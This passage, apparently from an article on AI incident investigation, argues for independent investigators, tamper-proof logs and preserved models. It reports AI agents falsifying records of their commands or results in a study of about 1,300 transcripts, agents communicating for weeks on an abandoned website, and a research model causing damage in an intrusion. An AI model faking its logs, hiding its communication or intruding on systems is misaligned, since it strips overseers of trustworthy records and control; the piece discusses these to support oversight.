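The restricted dates made it harder to judge what could happen again. In September Sen. Blumenthal's office described nearly 20,000 posts that outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether an incident is part of a wider pattern, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the investigators' report suggested that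 if companies won't voluntarily give neutral investigators "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", the law should require it for sufficiently severe incidents. That seems right, since a company with something to hide is unlikely to invite neutral investigators.

Investigators also need records they can trust. Unlike an aircraft, which can't rewrite its flight recorder, an AI agent may be able to tamper with its own logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked part of the record of their commands or the results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and they saw no agent succeed in erasing its earlier actions from the record, though they couldn't rule it out. Companies therefore need to keep a copy of the records where agents can't reach it.

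Investigators of AI incidents could have an advantage over crash investigators, because they can run the same model again with one condition changed. METR wants outside researchers to be able to do this. But after the July intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't test it. This was a sensible precaution, but any law that requires companies to shut down a dangerous model should also require them to preserve it and let independent investigators run it in isolation.
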